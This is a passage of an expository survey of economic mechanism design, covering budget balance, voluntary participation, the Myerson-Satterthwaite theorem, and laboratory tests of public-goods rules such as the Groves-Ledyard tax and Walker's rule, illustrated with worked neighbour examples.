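Balance for every message means that the payments always add up, but it does not limit what any one person has to pay. Suppose the neighbours use Walker's rule, and Ana asks for 10 square metres while Ben and Carla ask for nothing. The price per square metre is then 1 euro for Ana, −9 for Ben and 11 for Carla. Ana pays 10 euros, Ben receives 90, and Carla pays 110 for a bed that is worth 10 to her. The payments add up to 30 euros, as required, but Carla loses 100 euros and could have avoided the loss only by guessing what Ana and Ben would do. Under the quadratic tax, the same messages would hurt mainly Ana, because her request differed from the others'.

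The quantity can also be impossible. If Ana sends −5 and the others send 0, both rules set the bed's size at −5 square metres. Under Walker's rule, Ana receives 5 euros, Ben receives 30 and Carla pays 20. The payments again add up to the cost, now −15 euros.

Van Essen notes that under the rules of Groves and Ledyard, Hurwicz and Walker, and under his own, some messages would leave a person with a negative amount of something, and the theory does not say what happens then. Small mistakes do not cause this problem close to an equilibrium in which everyone has something to spare, but people may be far from equilibrium. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, tested Walker's rule with two later ones. Van Essen and Walker report that the groups were rarely in equilibrium and that many outcomes were neither affordable nor acceptable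 to the people concerned.

The same problem arises when people trade ordinary goods. According to Bochet (2003), *Subgame Perfect Implementation and the Walrasian Correspondence*, Hurwicz's 1979 rule and David Schmeidler's 1980 rule lead to market outcomes in equilibrium but can assign people negative quantities out of equilibrium, such as by requiring someone with two loaves to hand over five.

### Rules that always give a possible outcome

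Several economists designed trading rules that never hand out more goods than are available, whether or not people are in equilibrium. Bochet names Andrew Postlewaite and David Wettstein (1989), Guoqiang Tian (1992 and 2000), and Bhaskar Dutta, Arunava Sen and Rajiv Vohra (1995), among others.

This causes a problem when somebody ends up with all of one good or none of another. In an example adapted from Bochet, Ana and Ben start with two loaves and two cheeses each, and a loaf costs twice as much as a cheese. Ben likes a loaf twice as much as a cheese. Ana likes them equally, but values any cheese after her fourth only a third as much. At these prices she trades one loaf for Ben's two cheeses, leaving her with one loaf and all four cheeses.

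If Ana cared as much about the fifth cheese as about the first, this would no longer be a market equilibrium, because she would want to give up half a loaf for a fifth cheese, which doesn't exist. Both versions of Ana rank every division of the existing food the same way, so a rule that only hands out existing food cannot distinguish between them. In such cases the feasible rules reach a slightly wider set of outcomes, those that would be market equilibria if nobody could ask for more of a good than there is in total.

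Van Essen and Walker repaired the rule for public goods by asking for proposals that people can keep. Each person names the largest amount q_i they would accept and the highest price π_i they would pay per unit. They may not offer more money than they have. If the prices add up to less than the cost of a unit, the group buys nothing. Otherwise it buys the smallest amount that anyone named, and person i's price is

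p_i = c/n + π_i − (the average of all the named prices).

Suppose the neighbours offer 3, 2 and 1 euros a square metre and name 8, 7 and 5 square metres. The offers add up to 6, more than the price of 3, so they plant 5 square metres. Ana pays 2 euros a square metre, Ben pays 1 and Carla pays nothing. The total is 15 euros, the exact cost. The prices always add up to c because the differences from the average cancel. Nobody pays more than they offered or gets a larger bed than they agreed to, so the group can carry out the result without waiting for an equilibrium.

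The original version does not allow negative offers, so it cannot pay Carla to accept a bed larger than she wants. Alberti and Mantilla (2024), in *A mechanism requesting prices and quantities may increase the provision of heterogeneous public goods*, let people ask for compensation instead of offering a contribution. With that change, offers of 4, 1 and −2 for 8 square metres form an equilibrium in the original flower-bed example, and this equilibrium gives the Lindahl allocation.

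The repair also gives everyone a veto, since anyone can stop the project by naming a quantity of zero. If two people do so, neither can revive it alone, so having no flower bed is an equilibrium. Many other equilibria produce too little. The Lindahl allocation is the only efficient equilibrium, and the only one that no group could improve on by changing its members' proposals together. Under Walker's 1981 rule, every equilibrium is a Lindahl allocation, but a mistake on the way there may ruin someone, whereas mistakes under the newer rule are harmless.

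### What people need to know to reach equilibrium

All these results concern what happens once people are in a Nash equilibrium. If they have to work out the equilibrium in advance, Ana needs to know what the flower bed is worth to Ben and Carla to arrive at 17/3.

A participant needs to know only her own values if equilibrium is instead interpreted as the point where repeated play settles. Van Essen points out that this interpretation fits most experiments on public goods, in which subjects see only their own payoffs. Groves and Ledyard took a similar view of how their rule might work in practice. They thought the rule would be impractical to apply directly, and that the next step was to add an explicit procedure for adjusting messages. Vernon Smith had already tried such a procedure in small experiments with a simpler version of the rule.

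On this reading, the value of balance out of equilibrium depends on whether the early messages count. If the organiser waits for the messages to settle before collecting any money, nobody pays for mistakes along the way, and balance out of equilibrium matters little. But then the group gets no flower bed until the messages settle, which may never happen. If every round counts, each round's taxes have to cover that round's cost, and people have to be able to pay them.

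Repeated adjustment also gives people a reason to look ahead. Suppose Ana keeps sending 11/3 under the quadratic tax instead of 17/3. Ben and Carla each raise their messages by about 0.57 in response. The bed shrinks to about 7.1 square metres, but Ana's fines fall too, and she ends up about 54 euros better off instead of 51.50. Ben and Carla together lose about 3.70 euros. Free riding therefore returns, although the group as a whole loses only about 1.10 euros.

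Groves and Ledyard accept that a sophisticated person could gain by considering how others' messages will respond. They answer that a buyer of private goods in a market of limited size can also gain by considering the effect on prices. Economists usually assume that buyers ignore this effect, and Groves and Ledyard likewise assume that taxpayers ignore their effect on others' messages.

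## 1983 to 2000: Balance and the right to stay out

When people know only their own values, expected-externality payments lead to efficient decisions and balance the budget, but they can leave someone worse off than if she had not taken part.

Suppose Ben owns a piano that Ana would like to buy. Their values for it in thousands of euros, a for Ana and b for Ben, are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under the expected-externality rule, the piano goes to whoever values it more, and Ana pays Ben (a² − b²)/2 whether or not it changes hands. If Ben's value is 1, he is sure to keep the piano but pays Ana 1/3 on average. He would do better to refuse to take part, as would any owner with a value above about 0.18.

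Ana could offer Ben a fixed sum to take part. She expects to gain at least 1/6 from the scheme whatever her value, so 1/6 is the most she would always agree to pay. Ben may need 1/3, which leaves them 1/6 short.

### One seller and one buyer

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure between a buyer and a seller has an equilibrium in which they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, both are willing to take part once they know their own value, and no money comes from outside. The result assumes that the two values are independent, that every value within each trader's range is possible, that the two ranges overlap, and that both traders are risk-neutral with quasi-linear utility.

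The theorem covers any kind of bargaining, because a mediator could reach the same outcome using honest reports. The mediator would ask both traders for their values and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither trader would gain by lying, because a lie would amount to switching strategies in the original bargaining, and neither could gain from that.

If Ana's value rises slightly, she can behave as if it hadn't and still gain the increase multiplied by her chance of getting the piano. If it falls slightly, the same reasoning limits her loss. The decision rule therefore fixes how fast her expected payoff rises with her value, and the payments can only add or subtract a fixed amount. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, prove this for private information that consists of many numbers. So every efficient mechanism gives people the same expected payoffs as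 some set of Groves payments would.

With Vickrey's payments for one buyer and one seller, Ana pays Ben's value, b, when they trade, and Ben receives Ana's value, a. Each gains a − b, which is the whole gain from trade. If Ana's value is 0 or Ben's is 1, that person never gains anything, so the organiser cannot charge either trader a fixed fee without driving some people away. An efficient and voluntary mechanism must therefore give each trader at least the whole expected gain. Since trade creates that gain only once, an outsider must contribute at least the same amount again.

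Ana values the piano more than Ben half the time. When she does, the difference averages 1/3. The expected gain from trade is therefore 1/6, or about 167 euros, and the expected deficit is the same. Allowing a surplus doesn't help, since the problem is a shortage of money.

If the ranges only partly overlap, fees can cover some of the deficit. Suppose Ana's value lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Even at her lowest value, Ana expects to gain 0.125, and so does Ben at his highest, so the organiser can charge each of them that much. Trade creates about 0.52 on average, and the two fees reduce the required subsidy from that amount to 0.27. If Ana's lowest value were above Ben's highest, they could trade at a fixed price between the two without a subsidy.

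Gaps in the ranges can also make efficient trade possible. In an example by Myerson and Satterthwaite, the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal chances. Trade is efficient only when the values are 1 and 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces exactly those trades. But if every value in between has some probability, however small, the theorem applies again.

The assumption of quasi-linear utility also matters. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that when people will pay more for a good as they get richer, a buyer and a seller can trade it efficiently if their private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly.

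### The best the two can do alone

The same reasoning shows how much Ana and Ben can achieve without a subsidy. To keep Ana honest, the mechanism must give her an expected payoff that rises with her value at a rate equal to her chance of getting the piano. Averaged over her possible values, this payoff comes to 1 − a for each trade, and Ben's comes to b. Economists call these amounts information rents, and Wolitzky (2016) describes the general condition that the expected gains from trade must cover them.

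A trade creates a gain of a − b, and the traders must keep at least 1 − (a − b) on average. The budget can therefore balance only if a − b averages at least 1/2 over the trades they make. If they trade whenever Ana values the piano more, the average is only 1/3. To raise it while losing as little as possible, they should give up the trades with the smallest gains. If they trade only when a − b is at least d, the average is d + (1 − d)/3, which reaches 1/2 when d is 1/4.

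They then make only 9/16 of the worthwhile trades. Their expected gain is 9/64, or about 141 euros, 84 per cent of the 167 euros that efficient trade would create. A subsidy of 167 euros would add only 26 euros to the gains from trade, although the traders would also keep the subsidy.

A game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied achieves this best result. Ana and Ben each write down a price. If Ana's is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise Ben keeps the piano. The payments balance whatever they write. In equilibrium Ben asks for 2b/3 + 1/4 and Ana offers 2a/3 + 1/12. If the piano is worth 600 euros to Ben and 900 to Ana, he asks for 650, she offers 683, and they trade at 667. If it is worth 800 to her, she offers only 617, so they don't trade and forgo a gain of 200 euros.

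A profit-maximizing broker who controls the trade would block even more of it. The most profitable rule allows trade only when Ana's value exceeds Ben's by at least 1/2, pays Ben a − 1/2 and charges Ana b + 1/2. If the piano is worth 100 euros to Ben and 900 to Ana, Ben receives 400, Ana pays 600 and the broker keeps 200. On average, trade then creates only half of the possible gain, and the broker keeps half of that.

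### A test for any group

The comparison between a deficit and the fees people will pay works for any number of people and any kind of decision. Makowski and Mezzetti (1994) worked out in *Bayesian and Weakly Robust First Best Mechanisms* which mechanisms are efficient, exactly balanced and voluntary for people who know their own values. Krishna and Perry extended the result to multidimensional private information, as did Williams (1999) in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms*.

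The organiser starts with Groves payments that give each person the others' total value. The organiser then finds the value at which each person expects to gain least from taking part, which Krishna and Perry call the person's "most reluctant" type. Each person pays a fixed fee equal to that smallest expected gain, or receives compensation if it is negative. If the payments and fees together leave no deficit on average, then efficiency, balance and voluntary participation are compatible. Otherwise no mechanism has all three, because every efficient mechanism gives each person the same expected payoffs up to a fixed amount, and the fees are already as high as voluntary participation allows.

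Passing the test guarantees balance in every case, not only on average. Krishna and Perry start from the expected-externality payments, which always balance, and add fixed transfers between the participants. These transfers give all but one participant the expected payoff they would have under the Groves payments with fees. The last participant gets the rest, including any surplus.

The three heirs pass easily if none of them has a claim to the piano before they agree. An heir with a value of 0 gains nothing from the auction, so the fees are zero and the heirs make only the ordinary pivot payments, which raise money. Krishna and Perry point out that the same holds whenever a group divides goods that nobody dislikes and nobody yet owns, such as when a company divides scarce resources among its divisions.

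The test assumes that each person's possible values have no gaps. Krishna and Perry describe an auction in which one bidder's value can be anything from 0 to 3, while the other's is either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The seller can run a Vickrey auction and charge the bidder with the gap an extra 1/6 for any bid of 2 or more. That bidder still has no reason to lie, so the seller collects more than the maximum calculated from Groves payments.

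### Shared ownership

The piano is harder to trade when Ben owns all of it than when he and Ana own half each. Cramton and colleagues explained the difference by what each partner can keep by refusing to trade.

Suppose Ben owns a share r and Ana owns the rest, and they use the same payment as before, (a² − b²)/2 from Ana to Ben. Someone with value v and share r expects to gain

v²/2 + 1/6 − r·v

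by taking part. This is smallest when v equals r, and it is then 1/6 − r²/2. A partner with that value wins the piano with probability r, so on average they expect to end up with the share they already have. A partner with a higher value expects to buy and one with a lower value expects to sell, and both do better.

With equal shares the smallest gain is 1/24, so nobody refuses. With unequal shares, the partner with the smaller share may have to pay the other a fixed sum beforehand. This is possible if the two smallest gains add up to at least zero:

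1/3 − [r² + (1 − r)²]/2 ≥ 0.

If Ben owns everything, the left side is −1/6, the deficit Myerson and Satterthwaite found. The left side reaches zero when the larger share is about 79 per cent. If Ben owns 70 per cent, Ana pays him 100 euros under Cramton and colleagues' formula, and both are then willing to go ahead.

The limit on the largest share rises with the number of partners, to 82 per cent for 20 people and 88 per cent for 200. These figures assume that values are evenly spread over the range. For some other distributions, efficient division is possible even if one partner owns almost everything.

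If everyone's value comes from the same distribution, a sole owner fails the test however many buyers there are. Cramton and colleagues use this to argue against allocating licences by lottery, even when the winner may resell, because the winner becomes a sole owner who cannot be relied on to sell to the person who values the licence most. Krishna and Perry similarly argue that a government that privatises assets to raise as much money as possible cannot rely on later trade to put them in the right hands, because private bargaining over large assets is unlikely to be efficient.

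These results qualify the Coase theorem, the idea that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome no matter who owns what at the start. When values are private, initial ownership can determine whether an efficient outcome is possible. Unequal shares matter less when partners hold information about what the asset is worth to one another. The main difficulty then is that some partners know more than others, according to Moldovanu (2002), in *How to Dissolve a Partnership*. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the problem to two people negotiating over two assets, where each person's private information consists of three numbers.

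### More buyers and sellers

Competition reduces the deficit, which equalled the whole gain from trade when Ana and Ben were alone. Suppose three people each own a bicycle, which they value at 2, 4 and 6, and three others value a bicycle at 9, 7 and 5. Two bicycles should change hands, from the owners with values 2 and 4 to the buyers with values 9 and 7. Under Groves payments, each buyer pays 5, the value of the person who just misses out, and each seller receives 6, the highest value at which they would still have sold. The deficit is 2 and the total gain is 10.

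As the number of traders grows, the lowest value among those who get a bicycle and the highest value among those who don't tend to move closer together, and the deficit per trade shrinks. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists papers from 1985 to 2006 and beyond which prove that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. Cramton and colleagues cite a calculation by Thomas Gresik and Satterthwaite that, with six traders on each side and values spread evenly over the same range, the best voluntary and balanced mechanism achieves 99.31 per cent of the possible gains. If every trader could use all the units on offer instead of just one, two traders on each side would be enough for full efficiency.

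A second buyer can make all three aims compatible if the ranges of values differ. Suppose Ben's value lies between 0 and 1, and two buyers' values lie between 0 and 10. The winning buyer pays at least the other buyer's value, which is 3.33 on average, and Ben never needs more than 1 to sell the piano. The Groves payments therefore run a surplus on average. With only one such buyer, they would run a deficit of about 0.47.

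### Public goods in large groups

Even in small groups, the right to refuse can leave a public good without enough money to cover its cost. Clarke's payments always covered the gardener's bill, but they charged Carla 17 euros for gardening worth 16 to her. Now suppose that anyone can leave without paying, and that a streetlight costing 12 euros is worth 6 to Ana, 5 to Ben and 4 to Carla. The organiser cannot charge a fixed fee, because any of them might have valued the light at 0. Each pays only the part of the cost that the others' values don't cover, which is 3 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 1 for Carla. Together they pay 6 euros, half of the bill. Krishna and Perry use this shortfall to prove that no efficient and voluntary mechanism can always cover the cost when values may be as low as 0.

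More people make this problem worse, though they help a market. Suppose a flood wall costs 100 euros per resident and is equally likely to be worth 0 or 300 euros to each of them, independently of the others. In a town of 101 residents, the probability that the wall is worth building is above 99.9 per cent. Let Q be the probability that a voluntary, self-financing scheme builds it.

Residents who value the wall at 0 will not pay anything on average, so the others must pay at least 200Q euros each on average. A resident who values it at 300 euros can avoid this payment by claiming to value it at 0, but the lie reduces the chance that the wall is built. Her expected loss is 300 euros times that reduction. She will be honest only if this loss is at least 200Q euros, so Q can be at most 1.5 times the reduction.

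No scheme gives the residents more influence on average than a majority vote, in which each vote decides the result about 8 per cent of the time. Q is therefore at most 12 per cent, and at most 1.2 per cent in a town of 10,001 residents.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved under very mild conditions that if a yes-or-no decision needs everyone's agreement and people's private values are independent, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the group grows. The result requires that residents' possible values include some below their share of the cost. If everyone valued the flood wall at 100 euros or more, equal contributions would be enough.

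Adding people has opposite effects in the two settings because lying carries a different risk in each. Someone who understates her value for a bicycle may go without one, however large the market is, but if she understates her value for a flood wall, she still gets it if the others pay. If the group can shut out people who don't pay, as with a fenced park, a person who lies again risks going without, and larger groups can still provide the good.

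Bets on how people's reports will match can make all three aims compatible when values are related, but they are also hard to use in large groups because the organiser must know what each person believes about particular others. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) studies rules that ignore who is who, in groups where people may know a lot about their neighbours but little about distant members. It finds that the outcome becomes independent of what people want as the group grows, so either almost nothing changes or some people have to accept a loss.

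Their most striking example is American oil. Several landowners often draw on the same oil field, though it is generally agreed that running the field as a single unit is more efficient. Oil production in the United States began in 1859, but in 1975 as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were still not fully combined. Case studies by the economist Gary Libecap found that agreements to combine fields are harder to reach when there are more owners and more uncertainty about who gains. This fits the theory, though it doesn't rule out other obstacles to agreement.

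### When people may refuse

Voluntary participation is much easier to achieve if people commit early. Ana and Ben could sign a contract before either learns what the piano is worth to them. If Ana pays Ben 250 euros in addition to the expected-externality payment, each expects to gain about 83 euros, the piano always goes to the person who values it more, and the budget balances. But the contract has to bind Ben, who will regret signing if his value turns out to be high.

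The results on shared ownership guarantee only interim participation. A partner who was willing to take part may want to withdraw once the bids are in, as Ben does in the three heirs' bidding game. Trading rules that protect both sides in every case and keep honesty a dominant strategy have to forgo more trades.

A government need not let people refuse to take part. Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, study people who either value a project highly or don't. A vote can settle whether to carry it out, and if it passes, a lottery decides who pays, which they call a lottery draft. In the town of 101 residents, the organiser could build the flood wall if at least 34 people vote for it, then choose the payers at random. Everyone's expected bill is 100 euros if the wall goes ahead, so those who value it at 300 vote yes and the rest vote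 no. The decision is always efficient, and the payments cover the cost however people vote.

About half of the residents lose 100 euros each on average. Ledyard and Palfrey give three reasons why a planner might rule this out: respect for what people already have, laws that protect property, and a lack of power to enforce the bill. A planner who accepts compulsion may still care who bears the cost. If the people who want the wall most have to pay more for it, they have a reason to hide how much they value it. Ledyard and Palfrey show that the more of the cost the planner shifts onto them, the less often the group gets the project.

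## 1979 to 2017: What happens before people reach equilibrium

Ana, Ben and Carla may have to find the equilibrium of Groves and Ledyard's quadratic tax by trial, and pay taxes along the way. Suppose they plant a new bed every spring, and last year nobody asked for anything. Each now sends the message that would be best if the other two asked for nothing again. With γ = 1, Ana sends 6.6, Ben 4.8 and Carla 3, so the bed covers 14.4 square metres instead of the efficient 8. The taxes add up to 43.20 euros, which is exactly the cost of the bed. But Carla pays 16.02 euros for a bed so large that it is worth −17.28 euros to her, so she loses 33.30 euros that year.

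### Whether trial and error settles down

In *Are Groves–Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?* (1983), Muench and Walker gave an example suggesting that a very large economy could never reach an equilibrium under the quadratic tax, even though an efficient one exists. The flower bed shows how this can happen.

Ana's best message is the one at which a further square metre is worth as much to her as it adds to her tax:

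m_Ana = [11 + (−1 + γ/3)(m_Ben + m_Carla)] / (1 + 2γ/3).

If Ben asks for one more square metre, Ana's best message therefore changes by (−1 + γ/3)/(1 + 2γ/3). She wants to ask for less, to keep the bed at the size she likes, but the fines for disagreement give her a reason to move towards Ben's message. Ben and Carla respond in the same way. If all three reply at once to last year's messages, the error in the bed's size is multiplied by twice this fraction each year.

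| γ | Change in Ana's best message if Ben asks for 1 more | Next year's error in the bed's size, per square metre of error this year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.63 | −1.25 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

The swings grow when γ is below 0.75, and above 0.75 they shrink and the messages settle. At γ = 0.5, for example, a bed that starts at 0 square metres goes to 18, then to −4.5 and then to about 24.

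At γ = 3, Ana's best message is 11/3 whatever the others send, so she has a dominant strategy. The tax then matches the curvature of the neighbours' true values, and the organiser would have to know that curvature in advance.

Very large fines cause a different problem. With γ = 100, nobody wants to differ much from the others, so the bed grows slowly and would still be smaller than 3 square metres after ten years of best replies.

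For n neighbours whose values have the same curvature, the messages settle only if γ is greater than n(n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), or roughly half the number of people. With 100 neighbours and γ = 1, an error of one square metre becomes an error of about 49 the next year. A larger γ prevents this but makes payoffs almost flat, an argument by Muench and Walker that Healy and Mathevet (2012) summarise in *Designing Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments*. People may then gain too little from their best message to bother looking for it. In the three-person courtyard, if the others ask for nothing, Ana gains 36.30 euros by sending her best message when γ = 1, but only 0.89 euros when γ = 100.

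*Stability of the Groves and Ledyard mechanism* (1988) answers part of the objection. It shows that, under general assumptions about preferences, the equilibria can be made locally stable, meaning that best replies return to an equilibrium if they start close enough to it.

### Messages that reinforce one another

When γ is at least 3, a higher message from one neighbour never makes a lower message best for another. The messages are then complements, and the game is called supermodular. In general, a game is supermodular if messages lie between fixed limits and a person's gain from raising any part of her message never falls when another part of it, or any part of someone else's, increases. For smooth payoffs, this means the corresponding cross-derivatives of each person's payoff are at least zero.

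Under the quadratic tax, that cross-derivative is v_i″(y) + γ/n, so the game is supermodular if γ is at least n times the fastest rate at which anyone's marginal value falls. In the flower-bed example, this rate is 1 euro per square metre and n is 3, so a γ of at least 3 is enough.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that in a supermodular game, a wide range of learning processes ends up between the lowest and the highest equilibrium. If there is only one equilibrium, people who learn in these ways reach it. Several economists took this as a reason to design supermodular payment rules.

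Healy and Mathevet point out that the guarantee can fail to rule anything out. Suppose two people choose numbers between −100 and 100, and each person's best reply is twice the other's number. The game is supermodular, but it has equilibria at −100, 0 and 100, so the theorem allows any outcome. Best replies that start near 0, but not at 0, move away from it until they reach a limit, and without limits they would grow forever.

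Healy and Mathevet therefore prefer to require that best replies be a contraction, meaning that the best replies to any two sets of messages are closer together than the messages themselves. A contraction has exactly one equilibrium, and they prove that many kinds of learning lead to it. It is sufficient that, for each person, the responses of their best message to everyone else's messages, ignoring signs, add up to less than 1. The three neighbours' replies pass this test when γ exceeds 0.75, well below the 3 that supermodularity requires.

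### Laboratory tests of the quadratic tax

Vernon Smith's groups of five and eight reached the efficient amount quickly, but his version of the tax balanced the budget only at equilibrium. Another weakness, which Chen and Plott (1996) point out in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, is that Smith's subjects earned money only when the whole group agreed on an outcome, so a mistaken or manipulative message cost them nothing. Harstad and Marrese later tested a version that always balanced the budget, in groups of three and four, but they also required agreement.

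Chen and Plott instead paid people for every round. Four groups of five Caltech students played about 25 rounds with γ = 1 and as many with γ = 100, and two groups started with γ = 100. The efficient amount was 5 units, and one member of each group disliked the good in any amount. With these preferences, the game becomes supermodular at γ = 18. At γ = 1, if everyone replied simultaneously to the previous round, errors would grow by about 40 per cent a round.

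| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gains achieved | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Rounds with exactly the efficient amount | 28% | 47% |
| Messages equal to the equilibrium message | 38% | 80% |
| Messages that were best replies to the previous round | 40% | 80% |

The difference in total gains is small partly because the fines only move money between members of the group, so a person could lose heavily in a round that looked efficient overall. With γ = 100, everyone's equilibrium message was 1, so it is hard to tell from the results whether people worked out their best reply or copied the others.

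Four groups is a small sample, but later work supports the main result. *Dynamic Stability of Nash-Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms* reports that Chen and Tang ran 21 independent sessions over a longer series of rounds in 1998. Every group with a high γ quickly reached equilibrium and stayed there, unlike groups with a low γ or groups using Walker's 1981 rule.

Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard tried more values of γ in groups of five. For the values they used, best replies are a contraction from γ = 30 and the game is supermodular from γ = 80. Healy and Mathevet report that groups did not converge at γ = 1, converged very slowly at 10, and converged rapidly from 30 upwards. Groups therefore do not seem to need supermodularity to converge. Convergence was generally faster at higher values, but began to slow again at γ = 260.

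Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, found a similar pattern when they varied one parameter of Hal Varian's scheme for compensating people harmed by others' decisions. Groups at or just below the supermodular threshold converged much better than groups far below it. Moving from just below the threshold to the threshold, or from there to far beyond it, made no significant difference.

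In *Learning dynamics for mechanism design*, Healy (2006) compared five rules in the same setting, including the quadratic tax, Walker's rule and pivot payments. Subjects seemed to respond to what the others had done recently, and their choices most closely matched a best reply to the average of the last five rounds. Efficiency was highest under the rules with efficient equilibria that this kind of learning reaches from any starting point.

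### Honest reports that people do not learn to make

Dominant strategies should make this search unnecessary, yet many subjects misreport under pivot payments. Healy and Mathevet attribute this to lies that don't reduce the liar's payoff. Suppose a streetlight is worth 5 each to Ana and her two neighbours, and both neighbours report honestly. Ana gets the same result from any report of −10 or more. She can report 20 or −9 year after year without losing anything, so she never learns from experience to be honest. People who only reply to one another's recent reports can then settle on a Nash equilibrium with a bad decision, like the one in which Ana and Ben each claimed 20 for a light that was worth 1 to them. Groups settled on undesirable equilibria in both Healy's experiment and one by Timothy Cason and co-authors.

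Tatsuyoshi Saijo, Tomas Sjöström and Takehiko Yamato proposed a stricter standard, secure implementation, which requires honesty to be a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium to give the right decision. In their experiment with Cason, they compared a pivot payment that has many Nash equilibria with a Groves payment that has only one. Honesty was dominant under both, but subjects played the dominant strategy clearly more often under the payment with one equilibrium.

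The quadratic tax with γ = 3 meets this standard for the flower bed. Any change in Ana's message changes the size of the bed a little, so every departure from 11/3 lowers her payoff and she can learn from it. Whether dominant strategies work in practice thus depends partly on whether mistakes have noticeable consequences.

### Three rules for reaching Lindahl prices

Every equilibrium of Walker's rule is a Lindahl allocation, but people are unlikely to get there by trial and error. In the flower-bed example, Ana's best message is 11 − 2m_Ben, Ben's is 8 − 2m_Carla and Carla's is 5 − 2m_Ana, so errors double each round. If all three start at 0 and then choose their best messages given the previous round, the next bed is 24 square metres and the one after that is −24.

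Van Essen and colleagues compared this rule with two designed to be more stable, one by Kim (1993) and one by Chen (2002). Under Kim's rule, each person names an amount to add and predicts the total. Her price depends on the others' requests and predictions, and she also pays half the squared error of her own prediction. Chen's rule makes the price respond more strongly to the others' messages and also charges each person for the others' prediction errors. If the charges are high enough, Chen's rule is supermodular. Both rules balance the budget at equilibrium but usually not elsewhere.

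Nine groups of three students used each rule for 40 rounds. Each student knew only their own values and had a calculator for trying out possible messages. The good cost 12 experimental dollars a unit. The efficient amount was 9 units, which would give a group a total gain of 243. At the Lindahl allocation, one person paid 36, another paid 90 and the third received 18.

Messages did not settle under Walker's rule, and over the last 20 rounds groups achieved only 26 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 77 per cent under Kim's rule and 78 per cent under Chen's. Messages came closest to equilibrium under Chen's rule, but over the same rounds its taxes differed from the Lindahl taxes by an average of 408 per person, compared with 97 under Walker's rule and 30 under Kim's.

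The budget was also far out of balance under Chen's rule, with an average gap between taxes and cost of 971, four times the most that the good could be worth to the group. Under Kim's rule the average gap was 48. The size of the charges explains the difference. For example, if the requests add up to 9, two people predict 9 and the third predicts 14, Kim's rule collects 42.50 more than the good costs. Chen's rule, with the charges used in the experiment, collects 842.50 more than the good costs.

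Van Essen and colleagues also tried the lowest charges that keep Chen's rule supermodular. The imbalances fell by only 10 to 30 per cent, and messages ended up further from equilibrium.

They treat both surpluses and deficits as costs, although if the organiser counts as part of society, both are only transfers. Still, an organiser who wanted surpluses to pay for deficits would need large reserves under Chen's rule, and the participants would have to survive the swings. In the last 20 rounds, about 40 per cent of individual outcomes under Chen's rule left the person worse off than having no public good, compared with about 30 per cent under Walker's rule and 5 per cent under Kim's.

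Kim's rule is not supermodular, but best replies converge for the values in this experiment. The results are further evidence that a rule can perform tolerably without being supermodular. In a later experiment by Van Essen, a rule with smaller charges than Chen's also did better.

### Rules designed to converge and balance

Healy and Mathevet looked for a rule that reaches Lindahl allocations, converges and always balances the budget. They proved that no smooth rule can do all three if each message is a single number and the range of possible preferences is wide enough.

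The flower bed makes the reason visible. With single numbers, every equilibrium can be a Lindahl allocation only if each person faces a price that her own message cannot change. Ana therefore chooses her message so that the bed reaches the size she wants at her price, p_Ana:

m_Ana = 12 − p_Ana − m_Ben − m_Carla.

Ben's and Carla's messages follow the same pattern, with 9 and 6 in place of 12. The three prices always add up to 3, so adding the equations gives

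next year's size = 24 − 2 × this year's size.

Because the prices drop out, an error in the bed's size doubles every year, however the organiser makes the prices depend on the others' messages. The quadratic tax avoids this because its fines depend on a person's own message, but for the same reason its equilibria are not Lindahl allocations.

Healy and Mathevet's solution arranges people in a ring and asks each for two numbers, a request and a guess about the next person's request. The amount of the good is the average request. Ana's price cannot depend on her own request, but it rises when the previous person's guess of that request is high compared with what the others ask for. Ana pays a charge if her own guess is wrong and another if the guess about her is wrong. At equilibrium all guesses are correct, so the charges are zero and people who ask for more pay higher prices.

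These charges would leave a surplus or deficit out of equilibrium. In groups of five or more, the organiser can balance the budget for every set of messages by adding a payment to each person that depends only on the others' messages.

The rule requires quasi-linear utility, and the organiser must know upper and lower limits on how quickly people's values for further units fall. If those limits are far apart, the charges have to be extreme. Earlier results by Jordan and Kim show that no well-behaved rule for reaching Lindahl allocations converges for all preferences, so some restriction on preferences is unavoidable. Healy and Mathevet's case for their rule is theoretical. The rule keeps the money within the group, but it penalises wrong guesses, the kind of mistake that proved so expensive under Chen's rule.

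### Making mistakes harmless

The poor 2012 results led Van Essen and Walker to design their market-like rule, in which each person names a maximum quantity and a maximum price. Its payments balance for every set of proposals, and nobody pays more than they offered.

The rule also has many inefficient equilibria. Van Essen and Walker (2018), in *Are We There Yet?*, tested how much this matters in an experiment with the same values and cost as the earlier one. Twenty-seven groups of three played 40 rounds, and participants could also name negative prices to ask for compensation.

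No group settled on the Lindahl allocation. Nine groups settled on another equilibrium and stayed there in nearly every later round, buying 6 or 7 units instead of 9. They lost little by this, because the total gain is 216 with 6 units and 231 with 7, out of a possible 243. The four rules compare as follows over all 40 rounds.

| Rule | Average gain from the good (maximum 243) | Gain minus the budget imbalance | Individual outcomes worse than no public good |
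|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 79 | 79 | 29% |
| Kim | 164 | 101 | 11% |
| Chen | 163 | −1,051 | 39% |
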